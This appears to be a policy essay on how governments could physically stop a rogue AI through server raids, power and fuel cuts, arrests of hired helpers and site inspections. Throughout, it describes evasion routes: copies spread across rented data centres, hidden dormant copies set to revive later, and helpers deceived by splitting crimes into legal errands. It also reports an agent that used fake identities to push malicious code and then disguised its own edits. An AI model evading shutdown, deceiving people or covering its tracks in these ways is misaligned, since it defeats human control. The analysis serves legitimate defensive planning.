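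Nobody has reported a real case of a rogue AI with many copies, so there are only scenarios. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is an alternative to *AI 2027*, a well-known story about rapid AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after somebody publishes the weights of a capable model, and about 100,000 copies are running by that November. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much. They target the most harmful copies first and shut many of them down, but the total still grows to about a million in early 2027.

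The second scenario is a war game in Washington that also took *AI 2027* as its starting point. The players, who included people with government experience, shut the AI down internationally and unplugged the servers. One player said it took them a few months to get everything under control, and that by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed at the end that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, and they considered the game lost.

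Their verdict was a forecast about a superintelligence, and it assumed that such a system could survive on a few computers. If so, any series of raids is unlikely to be enough. The game is more useful as a warning about time, because the players had the power to unplug servers in many countries and still left the AI months to hide.

### How large a site does a capable copy need?

Those who favor seizing servers can reply that a copy hiding on a few computers is not yet doing much. To run large workloads or direct physical projects, it would need a sizeable fixed site, which police can find and enter.

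Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. A high-end server from 2025 with eight AI chips of 141 gigabytes each has

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

of fast memory. The one-terabyte model from the example above just fits, with some room for its work. The machine draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a workshop with a strong electrical connection could house it. A thousand of these machines need about 10 megawatts, as well as a large hall, heavy cooling and a long series of deliveries. The reply therefore works against an AI that wants thousands of copies thinking at once under its own roof, and it fails against one that can do its harm with a handful.

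Such an AI could hide how many machines it uses by renting a few in each of several hundred ordinary data centres, where they would stand among those of honest customers. The sites would be large and fixed, but the buildings would not look suspicious, so detection would depend on each owner noticing the unusual customer. Ånestrand describes a cloud provider that does notice. It extracts the weights and sells access to them, because it expects the authorities to confiscate its equipment without compensation. The example is invented, but the motive is plausible, and a government could weaken it by promising to pay for whatever it seizes.

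One measure Barnett and colleagues list is to concentrate AI computing in a small number of registered data centres. This would help with the AI's own buildings, because an unregistered site full of AI chips would then be suspicious in itself. They judge that the measure would still take significant effort to implement, and it becomes less useful as capable models come to need less hardware.

The reply applies only partly to physical projects. A workshop or laboratory has to stay where it is, but the servers that direct it can be in another country. In Ånestrand's scenario, a terrorist group begins work on a biological weapon with a small cluster of AI copies. Its outdated equipment and difficulty with laboratory experiments delay it for months. Police who seized that cluster might slow the project, but they would have to enter the laboratory to be sure of ending it.

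A raid on one site may help investigators find others, since servers can hold payment records, passwords and the addresses of machines they communicate with. The CyberBunker case is only modestly encouraging. German prosecutors opened 227 further cases against its customers but had to drop most of them because they could not identify the people involved, according to *Darknet operators of cyber bunker convicted and sentenced in Germany*. Xennt had deliberately never asked for names. An AI that expected a raid could be just as careful, but copies that work together need to communicate, which may leave a trail.

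Copies that are not running leave almost no trail. A disk in a drawer uses no electricity and sends no traffic, and a search of data centres will not find it. It is also harmless until someone connects it to a suitable machine. An AI that has lost its other copies and has no robots would need a person to do that.

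## Does cutting the electricity work?

A running copy of a rogue AI needs constant electricity, although a stored copy does not. Cutting the supply seems the simplest physical check, because the people who do it need no password and may not even have to enter the building. However, data centre owners plan for power cuts by installing batteries and generators, and an AI with its own premises could buy the same equipment.

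### Who opens the breaker

A large data centre usually takes its electricity from a high-voltage line that ends at a nearby substation, which often serves nobody else. An operator in the utility's control room can cut the current by remotely opening the substation's circuit breakers. A crew then drives out, opens a second switch that leaves a visible gap in the line, and padlocks it so nobody restores the supply by mistake. Many sites have a second line from another substation, which the utility also has to disconnect.

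Several authorities can order a power cut. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, can tell the utility to cut power in a shortage. Firefighters can demand a cut for their own safety, a court can order one, and the utility can disconnect a customer who hasn't paid. In every case the utility's own staff do the switching.

If the site has its own substation, cutting its power affects nobody else. A workshop or warehouse normally shares a feeder, a line from a substation that may supply a few thousand homes and businesses. Opening the breaker at the substation cuts power to all of them. To cut off one building, a crew has to open a switch or pull a fuse at the nearest pole or transformer, although some smart meters can disconnect a single customer remotely. If an armed group holds the street and utility workers can't reach it safely, the utility may have to choose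 between blacking out the whole feeder and leaving the site's power on.

Suddenly disconnecting the largest sites endangers the grid itself, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. A backup-power executive quoted in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) said the whole region could lose power if 2.6 gigawatts of data centres in West Texas disconnected at once. Operators who wanted to stop several giant sites would have to disconnect them in stages.

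Outsiders can sometimes cut the supply as well. A country that exports electricity can stop the flow, as Thailand did to parts of Myanmar in February 2025. In December 2015 hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off roughly 225,000 customers, but local crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Both methods cut power to whole districts, and a site with its own generator can keep running.

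People at the site can also shut off the generators, which a utility's control room cannot do. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's attacks on the United Arab Emirates, drones struck an Amazon data centre there and started a fire. The fire department shut off the mains and the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The strike came at about 4:30 p.m. local time, and at 9:41 p.m. Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. However, Amazon cooperated with the firefighters, and a rogue AI's helpers would not.

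### What keeps the computers running

Webb reports that data centres have equipment that disconnects them from the grid within milliseconds of a disturbance and switches them to backup power. The computers don't restart or slow down. Batteries usually carry the load for the first few minutes. Diesel generators start in well under a minute and take over, and on-site tanks commonly hold enough fuel for one to three days.

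Some data centres hardly use the grid. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centres worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas-fired generation operating in March 2026, with about 114 gigawatts more planned across 115 projects, almost 90 percent of them in the United States. One reason is that a grid connection can take as long as seven years. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found 46 American data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, that plan to build their own power plants. They account for roughly 30 percent of the data-centre capacity planned in the country.

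Many of these plants may never be built. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found that some developers planned to park truck-mounted turbines outside their buildings and others to reuse engines from Boeing 747s, and it raised the question of how many would follow through. Gas turbines and transformers are also in short supply, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), so an AI that wanted its own large plant would have to wait for equipment. But a campus in Abilene, Texas, uses ten 30-megawatt gas turbines as a primary power source, S&P Global reports, and Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at another Texas site, according to SemiAnalysis.

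Opening a breaker at the utility's substation would not cut power to an off-grid site. But the site would still depend on a gas pipeline, and few sites can store much gas. Closing one valve would soon stop the turbines unless the owner kept a second fuel in reserve. The pipeline company controls that valve and answers to the same police and courts as the electricity utility, so even an off-grid site depends on the host state.

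Solar panels need no deliveries. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts day and night, in a sunny place where panels produce on average a fifth of their rated output. It needs

10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 kilowatts of panels,

which cover about the area of a tennis court, and a battery for the night about twice the size of a large electric car's. A farm could have both without attracting attention. A 20-megawatt site would need two thousand times as much, including about half a square kilometre of panels, and anyone with satellite pictures could see it.

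### Four tankers or three cans

Diesel is the backup that an AI's helpers could set up most easily almost anywhere, so the daily fuel bill shows how long a site could survive without the grid. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a good large generator turns some 37 percent of it into electricity. Each kilowatt-hour therefore takes

1 ÷ (10 × 0.37) = 0.27 litres.

A site that draws 20 megawatts, cooling included, burns

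20,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.27 = 129,600 litres a day.

A road tanker carries a little over 30,000 litres, so the site needs about four of them every day. A single 10-kilowatt server, which could hold the one-terabyte model described earlier, burns

10 × 24 × 0.27 = 64.8 litres a day,

or a little more than three 20-litre cans. Small generators are less efficient, and the true figure may be closer to 90 litres, but the cans still fit in the boot of a car.

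At the large site, the police can make a power cut effective by stopping fuel deliveries, which a few officers at a roadblock could do. Four tankers a day to one gate are hard to hide, and each load comes from a depot that keeps records. Once deliveries stopped, the generators would run until their tanks were empty, perhaps two days after the utility cut the power. That is enough time for an AI to send copies of itself elsewhere, so the authorities would have to cut the data lines first or go in and shut off the generators.

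All of this depends on people in the host state. A foreign oil company could refuse to supply the depot, but it could not control who bought the fuel already there. In a collapsed state, the men at the roadblock might let the tankers through for a fee.

Controlling fuel would barely affect a single server. One 200-litre drum of generator fuel runs it for about three days, and a pickup truck can carry five drums, enough for two weeks. A fuel dealer could not distinguish the buyer from a farmer buying fuel for a pump. A helper could also power the server by running a cable from the house next door.

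Against a small site like this one, cutting the power is at most one step in a raid, because anyone who wants to stop the server has to find the building and get in. An officer who can reach the generator to switch it off can also take the server away, which prevents a restart.

The rented warehouse with its forty second-hand servers falls between these two. If each server drew 10 kilowatts, together they would use about 2,600 litres of fuel a day, and a small lorry would have to make a delivery every few days. The local dealer would probably notice such a customer but would have no reason to report a company that paid its bills, so the police would have to ask him.

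### Texas's switch for data centres

Texas already requires some data centres to accept disconnection. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) covers the grid run by ERCOT, which handles about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the power to disconnect data centres remotely as a so-called "kill switch". The law contains two duties, which cover different customers.

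One duty concerns "firm load shed", when an operator disconnects customers because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Utilities must have a procedure for cutting off customers who connect at transmission voltage, the high voltage of the long-distance network, and must install any equipment this needs before the customer connects. The duty applies only to connections made after 31 December 2025 and exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. The trade publication Utility Dive gave the duty's threshold as 75 megawatts, but the statute sets no such figure here. In *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the law firm Butler Snow also reads the duty as covering all non-critical customers at transmission voltage.

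The other duty applies to customers who request a new or expanded connection above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's utility regulator may lower. They must tell the utility about any backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand. In an energy emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility require such a customer "to either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load".

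A data centre told to draw less power from the grid can reduce its load or switch to diesel generators. Either fully complies, but only reducing the load could slow an AI, because a data centre running on diesel can keep every server on.

The threshold is also far too high for this purpose. Ignoring cooling, 75 megawatts can power 7,500 servers of 10 kilowatts each. The 20-megawatt site in the fuel example would fall under the disconnection duty if it connected at transmission voltage after 2025, but not under the backup duty, and the warehouse would fall under neither.

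In July 2026 the regulator applied the law to a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the order requires the site to be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes during a grid emergency, by opening physical breakers if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The regulator rejected the argument by the developer, Crusoe, and the intended operator, Ensign, that taking the entire site offline was disproportionate.

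Thirty minutes is fast for a grid emergency, and an hour's notice helps an honest operator save its customers' work. But a one-terabyte model can be copied to another site over a fast line in 13 minutes, so an hour's notice would also give a rogue AI time to copy itself several times.

The order may make data centres harder to stop. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that building beside a power plant in Texas "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant equipment that can run the site off the grid for a meaningful period, and he called his claim an untested assumption. If he is right, a law that makes it easier to disconnect data centres will also lead their owners to buy equipment that keeps them running when disconnected. The duty to disclose backup generators partly offsets this, because a response team would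 know how many generators it had to shut off.

The law doesn't mention dangerous AI. Its supporters had in mind Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when the grid operator cut off millions of households for days while nearby factories kept running, an executive of the power company NRG told Utility Dive when the governor signed the bill. When electricity is plentiful, neither duty would give an official grounds to disconnect a rogue AI. A judge might also read the law narrowly if officials tried to stretch it. In July 2026, the regulator approved another set of rules, under which data centres that drop off the grid during brief disturbances can be ordered to disconnect. At the time, industry groups questioned ERCOT's authority over its customers, and Webb noted that lawsuits could follow.

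Similar rules may spread. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found most grid operators' rules for connecting large customers inadequate and directed the operators to write new ones for data centres, according to Utility Dive. More sites may then have a breaker that somebody outside can open within minutes. Officials would need no new equipment to use it against an AI, but they would need a separate legal power. *The Law of Stop* proposes an emergency authority to order a halt at the level of infrastructure. It found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments it surveyed.

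States can also act before a site opens. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections for data centres while the state audited a queue of 474 gigawatts (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A pause like this could delay a large site if the AI's front company had applied for a connection, but would not affect a warehouse that already had one.

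### What a cut costs, and what it misses

Cutting power to a shared feeder can kill people. Hospitals normally have generators, but a patient on a ventilator at home may have only a few hours of battery, and water pumps may stop. In May 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas announced funding for backup power at hospitals, nursing homes, emergency centres and water utilities (*PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program*, 2026), which suggests that officials don't expect all of them to manage without it. Officials might be more willing to black out a district if more of these places had reliable backup. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are generally more likely to order emergency shutdowns when they know the harm will be manageable.

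If the AI rents space in somebody else's data centre, cutting the power also shuts down other customers' services, which may include a hospital's records or an ambulance dispatch system. Disabling the AI's account would spare them, so cutting power to the whole building makes sense only when nobody can tell which machines the AI is using or when the owner won't help.

A sudden power cut also destroys evidence, including any encryption keys in working memory and log entries that the machines have not yet written to disk. Those entries may show which outside computers the AI was contacting in the minutes before the cut. If the authorities have already copied the AI's traffic at the network company, they lose much less by cutting the power at once.

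Cutting the electricity doesn't stop what the AI has already started elsewhere. Helpers who have their instructions and money can finish the job, and malicious software on other people's computers keeps running. When the Amazon site in the Emirates went offline, the company advised its customers to restore their work from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". An AI could also prepare for a power cut by keeping backups in other regions.

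Turning the power back on is also risky. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and revives the AI once the authorities relax their measures. He suggests disabling the networks before restoring the power, so that a revived copy cannot reach the outside world. He also wants large power plants and grids to have a physical shutdown that software cannot override, and a restart that requires two people to prove their identity in person. These safeguards would protect equipment whose owners cooperate, but nobody can require them for a generator that a front company bought second-hand. Somebody would have to guard that generator's switch for as long as the servers remain in the building, and a bribed guard or technician could turn the power back on in a minute.

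## Who can arrest the people an AI pays or deceives?

The local police can arrest a guard who restarts a generator or carries a disk out of a raided building, even if they can't act against the AI that hired him. An AI without robots needs people like him for every physical job. Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run small businesses, has found that the agents also need people for paperwork. Its agent Luna manages a shop in San Francisco, but the company's staff had to sign the lease and help with permits, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026).

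An arrest removes the helper from the site and may deter others considering similar work. It also gives investigators his phone, his payment records and his account of the job, which may lead them to other helpers and to the next building. A conviction matters less for stopping the AI, because it usually comes months or years later. Police can also question people who have committed no crime. The guards who believed they were protecting an animation studio, for example, would have little reason to keep quiet once they learned the truth.

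### How easily agents find people

Luna hired two full-time employees for the shop without telling them at the interview that an AI would be their only boss. It then scheduled no one for the opening day and had to call one of them in at the last minute. Fortune (2026) reports that when a café run by another Andon Labs agent needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Andon Labs is the legal employer in these experiments, so an investigator would know which company to ask about the workers, but a rogue AI would have no such company behind it, or only a front.

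RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. The jobs are often trivial. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes one in which an agent asked for someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

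Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine were posted through connections designed for software rather than the ordinary web page. This doesn't prove that an AI posted them, since a person can use the same connections. An agent operating a web browser would also look like a person. Workers can't tell the difference either, as the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who used the software connections.

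The jobs had attracted 50,953 applications, an average of 168 each, but a few popular jobs drew much of that total and the median was 29. Far fewer people seem to have been hired. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 listed no hired worker, and when one of the researchers applied for a small task and completed it, the poster never accepted the application or paid. The study is therefore better evidence that strangers are willing to work for an unknown employer than that agents can already manage a workforce.

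Paying people is easier than talking them into something they don't want to do. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, accidentally observed an AI agent attempting such persuasion. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

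AISI found unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. AISI also cannot tell when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The maintainer's refusal is only mildly reassuring, because checking code was part of his role, while a courier is not expected to check what a parcel is for.

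An AI may not need to change anyone's mind if it can find people already inclined to help. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a chatbot companion told him his plan was "very wise". The sentencing judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement had influenced a vulnerable man, but noted that he had wanted to kill before those conversations, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*.

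### What a helper has to know

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI that hires workers is not a person under any legal system. Prosecutors therefore can't charge the AI, and some charges against its helpers also become harder to bring.

Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. According to the legal forum Just Security, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly joined such an agreement and intended that someone carry out the crime. English law, Krook's focus, requires at least two parties to agree. If a helper has dealt only with an AI, there may be no second party. Two helpers hired by the AI can be guilty of conspiracy, whatever the AI's legal status, if they know what they are doing and agree with each other.

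Another problem arises when the helper does not know he is taking part in a crime. English courts call such a person an innocent agent and hold whoever used him responsible. Krook gives the example of a man who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who took a bite and handed it to their child. The child died, and the husband was guilty of murder. If the planner is a rogue AI, there may be nobody to prosecute in the husband's place. An AI could divide a plan into errands that are each legal, such as renting storage space or buying tickets to a match, and give each to a different person.

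Krook asks whether the user, the AI, its developer or the hired helper would be liable in each of five scenarios. He finds no liability in nine of the 20 outcomes. Five of those nine concern the AI itself, so only four involve a person or company the police might otherwise pursue. In every scenario, the helper's liability depends on what he knew, just as it would if his employer were human.

To be guilty, a person hired by an AI has to know about the crime, but he doesn't have to know who hired him. Krook cites an English rule that a person who helps with an offence must know its "essential matters", and the payer's identity isn't normally one of them. A man who sets fire to a building for money can't defend himself by saying he thought a person had hired him. Deliberately asking no questions may not protect him either, since courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. The table gives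 a rough guide to what prosecutors would have to prove for different jobs, though the details vary between countries.

| What the helper does | Offence that may apply | What he must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Sets fire to a building | Arson | That he was starting a fire, or risking one |
| Damages a power line or a factory | Criminal damage or sabotage | That he was causing damage, or risking it; sabotage laws may also require a link to a foreign state |
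| Opens an account or rents premises in a false name | Fraud or identity theft | That the details were false, and often that he was acting dishonestly |
| Keeps explosives or a dangerous pathogen without a licence | Unlicensed possession | Often only that he had the item |
| Guards a door, delivers a crate, replaces a disk | None by itself | The crime that his work assists |

The main gap is in the last row, which covers most of what a rogue AI would need day to day. Someone who replaces disks in a rented warehouse has done nothing illegal unless he knows what the servers are being used for. Police who know that the servers hold a rogue AI could tell him so in writing, and he could then no longer claim ignorance. But they could arrest him only if running a rogue AI were a crime in that country, or if the AI were committing a crime that he knew about.

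Krook would go further and make helpers liable regardless of intent when the risk is common knowledge. He also expects courts may require helpers to take reasonable care when an agent gives them work. Either change would make it easier to arrest the man with the disks. But it would also give a deceived courier a reason to hide from the police when he realises what he has delivered, and investigators need him to come forward.

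The Chail case did not settle how the law should treat an AI that instigates a crime. The judge considered the chatbot's influence on Chail but, as Krook notes, did not decide whether the AI was culpable and did not focus on the liability of the company behind Replika, the app Chail used. The question hardly affected the outcome for Chail, whom police had arrested in the castle grounds with his weapon.

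### A warehouse fire ordered over Telegram

Russian recruiters have been hiring strangers online for arson and sabotage, much as an AI might. On 20 March 2024, a group of young men burned a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. The damage and repairs cost about £1 million. Dylan Earl ran the operation from his bedroom in Leicestershire after offering his services on Telegram to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Six Britons get up to 23 years*. CFJC Today reports that the judge said Earl had belonged to many pro-Russian propaganda channels before his recruitment.

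Earl brought in Jake Reeves, who found three more men, Nii Mensah, Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*, those three did not know they were working for Wagner. A court still convicted them of aggravated arson, because they had started a large fire in a built-up area and endangered lives. In October 2025 the judge sentenced Mensah to nine years in prison, Rose to eight and Asmena to seven. Earl received 17 years and Reeves 12.

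The evidence came from ordinary police work in London. Police used cameras and phone records to trace the car that took the men to the warehouse. They also recovered a video of the fire, which Mensah had filmed and streamed live to Earl. A knife left at the scene had Rose's DNA on it. Messages showed that Earl was also planning to burn a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a critic of the Russian state. The messages also proved that another man, Ashton Evans, knew of that plot and hadn't reported it. Evans was sentenced to nine years, which also covered a drugs offence.

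The investigation shows how arrests can reveal the next target, but it went no further than the group's British members. None of the six men sentenced was from Wagner. *Ringleader of Wagner-directed UK arson on Ukrainian business jailed* reports that Earl had also talked with his handler about burning a warehouse in the Czech Republic and kidnapping a co-founder of the finance app Revolut. The handler could presumably look for someone else to do both. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London* describes the men as "proxies", and losing a proxy does little harm to an organisation in Russia.

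Earl and Reeves also pleaded guilty to offences under the National Security Act 2023, a British law against hostile activity by foreign states. Those charges depended on the Russian connection. If a rogue AI with no state behind it had ordered the same fire, prosecutors probably could not have brought those charges but could still have prosecuted the arson. Mensah and Asmena were sentenced for arson alone.

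### Laptops in an Arizona house

The North Korean remote-worker schemes resemble a rogue AI's position even more closely, because the people directing them could do everything except be physically present. Skilled workers posed as Americans to get remote jobs at American companies, which sent laptops to what they believed were their new employees' homes. An American helper received the laptops and kept them running and online, so that the workers could connect to them from abroad and appear to be working in the United States.

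Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" at her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that she helped the workers get jobs at 309 American companies and that the scheme used 68 stolen identities. She pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

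Agents had seized the laptops much earlier, in October 2023, when they searched her house with a warrant. They took more than 90, with notes recording which company and stolen identity went with each. That single search disconnected the remote workers from those machines and gave investigators a list of employers to warn. An assistant director of the FBI said that even a government as sophisticated as North Korea's could not succeed without willing American helpers. His statement came from a press release about a criminal sentence the FBI had helped to obtain, but the scheme did depend on somebody in the United States plugging in the laptops.

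Two of Chapman's three convictions were for conspiracy, and her partners included people in other countries. If she had worked alone for an AI, prosecutors might have had to charge her with fraud and money laundering instead of conspiracy. One person can commit either offence alone, but proving it may require more evidence of what she personally did.

Two more organisers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. They pleaded guilty only to conspiracy charges. An AI employer would have made less difference in their case, because they had worked with each other and with other American helpers.

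### When the helper is abroad

Eight other defendants, indicted in June 2025 in the same investigation, were still at large when the judge sentenced the Wangs. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information related to them and a ninth suspect. Investigators had also seized 17 web domains and 29 financial accounts that the scheme used, which can cost a network money but does not put anyone in custody.

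A state that wants to try a suspect who is abroad can ask the host state to extradite him, which means handing him over. The request normally includes an arrest warrant and a summary of the evidence. Police in the host state arrest the suspect, and a local judge checks the request against local law and the treaty between the two countries. A minister often makes the final decision. The process can take a few weeks if the suspect agrees to go, or years if he appeals. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, although some will try them at home.

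Extradition cannot replace the host state's police, because it begins with an arrest that only they can make. That arrest is also the step that would hurt a rogue AI. Once a technician it paid or deceived is in custody and investigators have his phone, where he is tried matters much less to the AI.

A judge could refuse to extradite someone charged under a new law against helping rogue AI, because most extradition treaties, like many on legal assistance, require the act to be a crime in both countries. If replacing disks for a rogue AI is a crime only in the requesting state, a foreign court may have to let the technician go. Prosecutors would have a better chance with fraud or arson, which are crimes almost everywhere.

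Foreign police can also wait for a suspect to travel. They can use Interpol, which links national police forces, to circulate a notice asking other countries to find and provisionally arrest him, although each country decides whether to act on it. This may work against an organiser who travels abroad, but is unlikely to catch a guard who has never left his home province. Secret services have sometimes abducted people instead, as Israeli agents did with the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960. That operation took months to prepare and caused a diplomatic crisis, so a government could hardly use the method against every courier and electrician.

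A job platform, phone company or foreign embassy could remotely warn helpers who don't know they are working for a rogue AI, which would be easier than arresting them. The guards at a warehouse, for example, might quit after one convincing call, and their employer would have to explain to their replacements why they left. But the AI could tell its staff in advance to expect lies from a competitor, and a stranger on the phone has less authority than a police officer at the door. A call also wouldn't stop helpers who already know they work for the AI and don't care.

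Outsiders can offer even less to people who help because of a threat. Someone whose family is in danger needs a safe place to go before he can stop helping or talk to investigators. A functioning state can move and guard the family, and courts in many countries would also count his fear in his favour.

### Are helpers too cheap to be worth arresting?

Arresting helpers may achieve little if an AI can replace each of them within a day. The median job Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman paid $25, and the most popular one had 7,815 applicants. An AI can write a new advertisement in seconds, but police need officers, interview rooms and lawyers for every person they detain. The Wangs' scheme continued until October 2024, a year after the search of Chapman's house.

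This objection is largely right for errands. Arresting one courier won't deter the next if he doesn't know he is working for an AI, and thousands of people can carry a box across a town. Police would usually do better to follow the box than to detain everyone who handles it.

It is weaker for people who have to be reliable, skilled or discreet. The two Wangs and four other American helpers together received nearly $700,000, or on average

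700,000 ÷ 6 ≈ $117,000 each,

for several years of hosting computers and running front companies. An AI that wanted somebody to maintain its servers, or to work in its laboratory without asking questions, would be looking for this kind of person. Losing one would cost it a trained worker, the equipment in his care and possibly an identity that others trusted. The search in Arizona cost the North Koreans their helper's services and more than 90 working laptops in one day.

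Prison sentences may also deter people from knowingly helping, but the American cases are too recent to show this. The Wangs' activity ended before the judge sentenced Chapman, so her punishment could not have deterred them. The Justice Department dates the convictions since then to July and December 2025 and to February, March and April 2026. They show that investigators keep finding helpers, but not how many people turned down the work.

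Hiring strangers also exposes the AI to discovery. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to screen the RentAHuman jobs for signs of abuse, such as requests for accounts in other people's names. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false alarm. The site had no such screening when they examined it, but a platform could add it without involving the police. An AI could then move to private messages or to another platform, where it might find fewer applicants.

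Undercover officers can apply for the jobs an AI advertises. An AI that hires people by phone has few ways to tell an officer from any other applicant, and if it hires one as a guard, it will have to give him the address. A foreign agency could find the address the same way, but it would need the local police to arrest the other guards.

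## Who can inspect a suspicious facility?

An undercover guard or a satellite image can give investigators an address, but they need to know what is inside the building before they arrest anyone or cut off a street's electricity. To find out, someone has to enter, with either the occupants' consent or the power to overrule them.

### What shows from outside

The best commercial satellites show details about 30 centimetres across, so analysts can follow a data centre's construction from the foundations to the rooftop cooling units. New power lines and a substation suggest how much electricity the owner expects to use. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so infrared images give a rough idea of how much of the site is running. Customs records show what has arrived from abroad. Network companies can see how much data the site exchanges and with which addresses, though encryption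 usually hides the content.

These methods work best on large sites. The hypothetical warehouse with forty servers would give off about 400 kilowatts of heat, as might an industrial bakery. A single server gives off as much heat as five domestic fan heaters.

Even a perfect picture of a large site does not show what the site is used for. A data centre running a rogue AI looks like one that renders animated films, and a laboratory can grow a dangerous bacterium in the same kind of steel tanks that a vaccine factory uses. Analysts have counted new buildings at Myanmar's scam compounds from satellite pictures, but the pictures do not show who works inside or whether they are free to leave.

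An inspector inside the building can answer such questions, but she learns little from looking at a row of servers. A technician has to log in, list the running programs and copy the records, which may require passwords that the staff won't give up. In a laboratory, she can wipe a bench with a cloth and send the cloth for analysis, because traces often remain after somebody has cleared the room. She can also check the names of the people there and question them separately.

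### A fire officer at the door

In most countries, several kinds of inspector already have a right to visit ordinary businesses, so officials don't need an AI law to get in. Each inspector might notice something odd.

| Inspector | Usual reason for a visit | What might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Wiring, exits, stored fuel | Heavy cables, batteries and diesel in a supposed animation studio |
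| Labour | Hours, pay, workplace safety | Staff who have never met their employer |
| Environmental | Fumes, noise, chemical waste | A generator that runs day and night |
| Biosafety | Licences for dangerous organisms | Cultures or equipment that the licence doesn't cover |
| Tax | Accounts and payroll | Wages and rent but no customers |

The occupant can sometimes refuse an inspection. In 1967 the US Supreme Court held that Seattle's fire inspectors needed a warrant to enter Norman See's locked warehouse after he refused to let them in. But the court also held that officials could get a warrant without evidence of a particular violation. It may be enough that the building is due for a routine check.

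A routine visit can lead to a police search within hours. A fire officer who comes to inspect the fuel store and finds forty servers can't normally search the disks or desks, but can tell the police, who can use the officer's statement to ask a judge for a criminal warrant. If the police sent the officer as a pretext, a court may later exclude the evidence, which could ruin a prosecution but would not restart the AI. In England, fire officers can also close a building immediately if it puts people at serious and imminent risk, without having to prove anything about the software.

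In December 2022 a local code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and vials labelled with the names of infectious diseases. It belonged to a company that sold medical test kits. Even in a functioning state, the full search came about three months later, after a judge issued an inspection warrant. No foreign analyst would have noticed the hose. Discoveries like this depend on a town that still pays inspectors to walk around it, and on inspectors who refuse bribes.

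### How international inspectors get in

Two organisations have long experience of inspecting sites inside sovereign states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In both systems, the state first declares its relevant sites and materials, and inspectors then visit and compare the declaration with what they find.

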